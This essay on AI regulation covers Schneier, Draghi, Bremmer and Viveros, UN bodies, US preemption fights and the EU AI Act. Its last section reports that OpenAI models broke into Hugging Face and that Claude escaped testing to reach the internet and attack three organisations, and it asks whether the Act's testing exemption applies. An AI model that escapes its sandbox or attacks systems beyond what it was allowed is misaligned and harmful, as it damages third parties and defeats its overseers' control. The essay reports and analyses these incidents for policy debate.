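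A company can estimate some of the work itself. An employer in Colorado might turn down 2,000 applicants a year after using ranking software. If 5 percent of them ask for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 50 hours a year. If 30 percent ask, they take 300 hours. Nobody knows yet which figure is closer to what will happen, and the estimate leaves out lawyers, record-keeping and changes to the software.

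Guests who sell governance software argue that governance makes companies faster, and the title of Christiaens's episode refers to a move from governance to "enablement". Their claim is plausible when the alternative is a slow committee. Staff who know the limits in advance can start work without waiting for a meeting, and reusing a decision is quicker than making it again. Finding a problem with the data before training a model on it also saves time.

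It is much less clear that governance is faster than having no review. A company that lets staff use AI without review will usually launch sooner, and it may avoid problems for years by luck. The best argument for governance is that the company's AI could harm people or break the law, and that argument holds even if governance slows the company down.

The guests' customers are also unusual, because companies that buy governance software tend to have many AI systems and a slow approval process already. Vendors would have better evidence if they compared how long approvals took before and after a company changed its process, and counted how many systems later caused trouble. Until a vendor can show these figures, a company with twenty AI tools could reasonably start with a spreadsheet and one person responsible for it, and buy software if that person can't keep up.

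## Should governments regulate AI, and at what level?

Bruce Schneier thinks governments should regulate AI even if that slows its development. In May 2024 Cotton asked him about the common reaction that regulation stops innovation. Schneier answered that medicine, aviation and restaurants all innovate under rules, and that slower innovation is acceptable where lives are at stake. He also said no industry had become safer without government pressure.

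### What rules cost in other industries

Schneier's examples show that innovation can survive regulation, but not how much of it a country gives up, which depends on the rule. A restaurant can change its menu immediately because hygiene inspectors check the kitchen, not the recipes, but an aircraft maker has to wait for a regulator to certify a new design, which can take years.

Medicine is a difficult example for him. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more than they gained. Later economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. But the older safety rule had just kept the American market free of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Someone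 could reasonably support the safety rule and doubt the effectiveness rule.

The EU AI Act regulates hiring software more like a restaurant than an aircraft, because the provider will assess its own system. Most of the cost of complying will come from paperwork and design changes.

Schneier's point about lives also applies to only part of the Act. A faulty lift can kill someone, while the usual harm from faulty hiring software is that someone misses out on a job. There may be good reasons to slow down hiring software too, but they concern fairness and people's livelihoods.

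### Has any industry become safer on its own?

Cotton did not challenge Schneier's historical claim, which is probably false if taken literally. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods since 1894. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery, and deaths from anaesthesia fell sharply over the following decades.

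Schneier could reply that anaesthetists were afraid of lawsuits, and that courts are part of government. This is fair, but it makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, since people can sue companies in nearly every industry.

Seat belts are better evidence for his argument. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. Yet only about one in seven Americans in the front seat wore a belt in the early 1980s, before states began to require it, compared with about nine in ten now.

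A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend, which is that companies make their products safer without a law when they or their insurers have to pay for accidents. This may happen with some AI. If a company's agent deletes a customer's accounts, the customer will probably take legal action. But a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never find out, in which case the employer pays nothing for the mistake. The case for government rules is much stronger in situations like this.

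### The case for waiting

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made one of the strongest cases against Schneier's view in a speech in September 2025, a year after his report on European competitiveness. He wanted the EU to pause the Act's rules for high-risk systems until it understood their drawbacks better. He cited research suggesting that the EU's data protection law had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 percent compared with American ones. He did not object to regulation in general, and said that the Act's first bans had caused no major complications.

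The argument is strongest for small companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If the documents for a hiring tool cost €200,000, a company with sales of €2 million would spend 10% of its annual revenue on them, while a company with sales of €2 billion would spend 0.01%. A law meant to restrain large technology companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

However, more expensive data doesn't prove that Europe lost valuable products, and the 20 percent figure leaves out what people gained in privacy. Draghi also blamed Europe's weak technology sector on a shortage of investment and a fragmented market in his report. Still, he got much of what he asked for when the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The missing technical standards were a good reason for a delay, but a delay is harder to defend as a way to learn about the rules' drawbacks, because nobody can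 observe the effects of rules that don't yet apply.

### What Schneier would regulate

Schneier wants governments to regulate human conduct more than tools. A criminal who clones a woman's voice to get money from her father has committed fraud, and a law against fraud doesn't need to mention voice cloning. Laws about conduct go out of date more slowly than laws about tools.

Rules about conduct work less well when nobody intended the harm. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, there may be no guilty person to charge. The legal question would then be whether the company that ran the test had taken enough care, and someone would have to define careful testing to answer it. Rules about conduct can therefore end up regulating the technology too.

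He would also put heavier duties on larger firms. California's September 2025 law on the most powerful models similarly places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large firms can afford to comply and usually reach more people. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small company can also release a powerful model.

Schneier also wants governments to enforce competition law. A customer who distrusts one AI company has little power unless there is another to switch to. But competition can also push companies to release models before they have finished testing them, so breaking up large firms would not remove the need for safety rules.

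His most ambitious proposal is a public AI model, which would give people an alternative to models that companies build for profit. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published one called Apertus, along with details of its training data. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a usable model, although it was well behind the best commercial ones. A government that wanted to match those would have to spend far more, and keep spending as commercial models improved.

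Schneier called the EU AI Act a good first attempt that generative AI had overtaken during drafting. The timing supports his view, since the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, which also counts in the Act's favour because they were able to change it before it passed.

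### National or global rules?

Cotton asked Schneier, Ian Bremmer and Jimena Viveros whether rules should be national or global. Schneier accepts a patchwork of laws and does not expect countries to harmonise them. Viveros thinks national rules fail because the technology crosses borders, and she wants states to make binding commitments. Bremmer wants global rules for some dangers and expects companies to move faster than governments.

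The UN set up Bremmer and Viveros's panel, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its five principles were that AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop together with the governance of data, bring governments and other groups into a shared network, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. They cover who should take part in some detail but specify little that an AI company would have to do.

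Viveros's argument works well for some dangers and poorly for others. If one country forbids a model that helps people make biological weapons, somebody can build it elsewhere and a user at home can download it. A national rule on AI in hiring is much easier to enforce, because the applicant, the employer and the job are usually in the same country, and a court there can fine the employer wherever the software came from. Bremmer's approach of choosing the level of regulation according to the danger therefore seems better than using one level for all AI.

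Rival governments would still have to agree, and they would need a way to check that states keep any binding commitments. Inspectors can count missiles, but checking what a company is training in a data centre is harder, and governments may not want foreigners to look.

Bremmer also values the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to follow EU rules because the EU market is large. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012. The effect can work without a treaty, because a company that wants to sell in Europe may follow the EU's rules everywhere if making a separate European version would be expensive.

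Training a leading model twice would be very expensive, so EU rules about training could have a strong effect outside Europe. The effect is likely to be weaker when a company can keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. European rules can influence foreign governments only while those governments want to follow them, and Colorado has already moved away from the EU's approach.

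### What the UN has produced

In September 2024, six months after the episode with Bremmer and Viveros, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. In the compact, they agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it. The compact isn't legally binding.

The advisory body had recommended both in its final report that month. It had also found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent international efforts to govern AI, most of them led by rich countries. This supports Viveros's worry about gaps and is a good reason to hold discussions at the UN, where every country has a seat.

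The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. It publishes a yearly report on the evidence without telling countries what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

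The UN has created the institutions it promised, but none of them can make a company or a state do anything. A scientific panel may still be useful, because governments can hardly agree on a limit for dangerous models if they disagree about what the models can do. But the panel falls well short of the binding commitments Viveros wanted, and the country with most of the leading AI companies opposed even this.

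The closest thing to a binding agreement was a treaty on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. It exempts national security and lets each state choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. Those are large exceptions for anyone worried about military AI or the companies that build the most powerful models.

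### Washington against the states

In the United States, the argument over which level of government should regulate AI is mostly between the federal government and the states. When Cotton's guests spoke in spring 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because Congress doesn't have to vote on them.

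Congress has passed some narrow rules. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is close to what Schneier recommended, since it punishes what a person does with the image regardless of which tool made it.

Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from making their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November.

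Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

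EPIC is right that a president can't cancel a state law by order. Congress can override state laws, and an agency sometimes can too, using powers Congress has given it. But a state that expects an order to lead to a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may weaken its law or decide not to pass one.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), so a future president could not abolish them by order. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

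The best argument for overriding state laws is that fifty different laws are expensive to follow, especially for a small company. That argument is much stronger if Congress replaces them with a good national law. If Congress adds few duties of its own, it simplifies compliance mainly by removing rules. The three-year limit would reduce the damage if Congress then did nothing, although three years is a long time in AI.

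*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that by September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then need Democratic votes to override state laws. But the Obernolte-Trahan draft shows that some Democrats are willing to consider overriding them, and Trump can veto any stricter law the new Congress passes.

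Schneier's forecast has held up well so far, as neither countries nor American states have harmonised their laws. This patchwork lets governments try different rules and copy the ones that work, but it also gives companies reasons to move their riskiest work to wherever the rules are weakest.

### The Commission and the escaped agents

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 may provide the first serious test of the Act's rules for powerful models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

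In October, the European Commission asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

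It isn't clear that the Act covers the two breaches, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October. If the exemption applies, a company could be free of these rules when its newest model is least understood.

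The Commission has two possible answers. The stronger one seems to be that providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The other answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks a real company is clearly operating outside the laboratory. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and nobody planned these attacks.

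The case gives some support to Bremmer's expectation that companies will outpace governments. At least five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and any formal investigation, and both companies can release new models in that time. But a slow investigation can still change how companies behave, just as airlines learn from accident reports that often take investigators more than a year.

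It is also relevant to the argument between Schneier and Viveros. Both companies are American, and so is Hugging Face, but they sell in Europe, so the Commission can demand documents from them and fine them without a global treaty. It would have much less power over a developer with no European business, even if that developer's agents attacked a European hospital. National and regional rules can therefore reach further than Viveros suggested, though mainly when a company has customers there that it doesn't want to lose.
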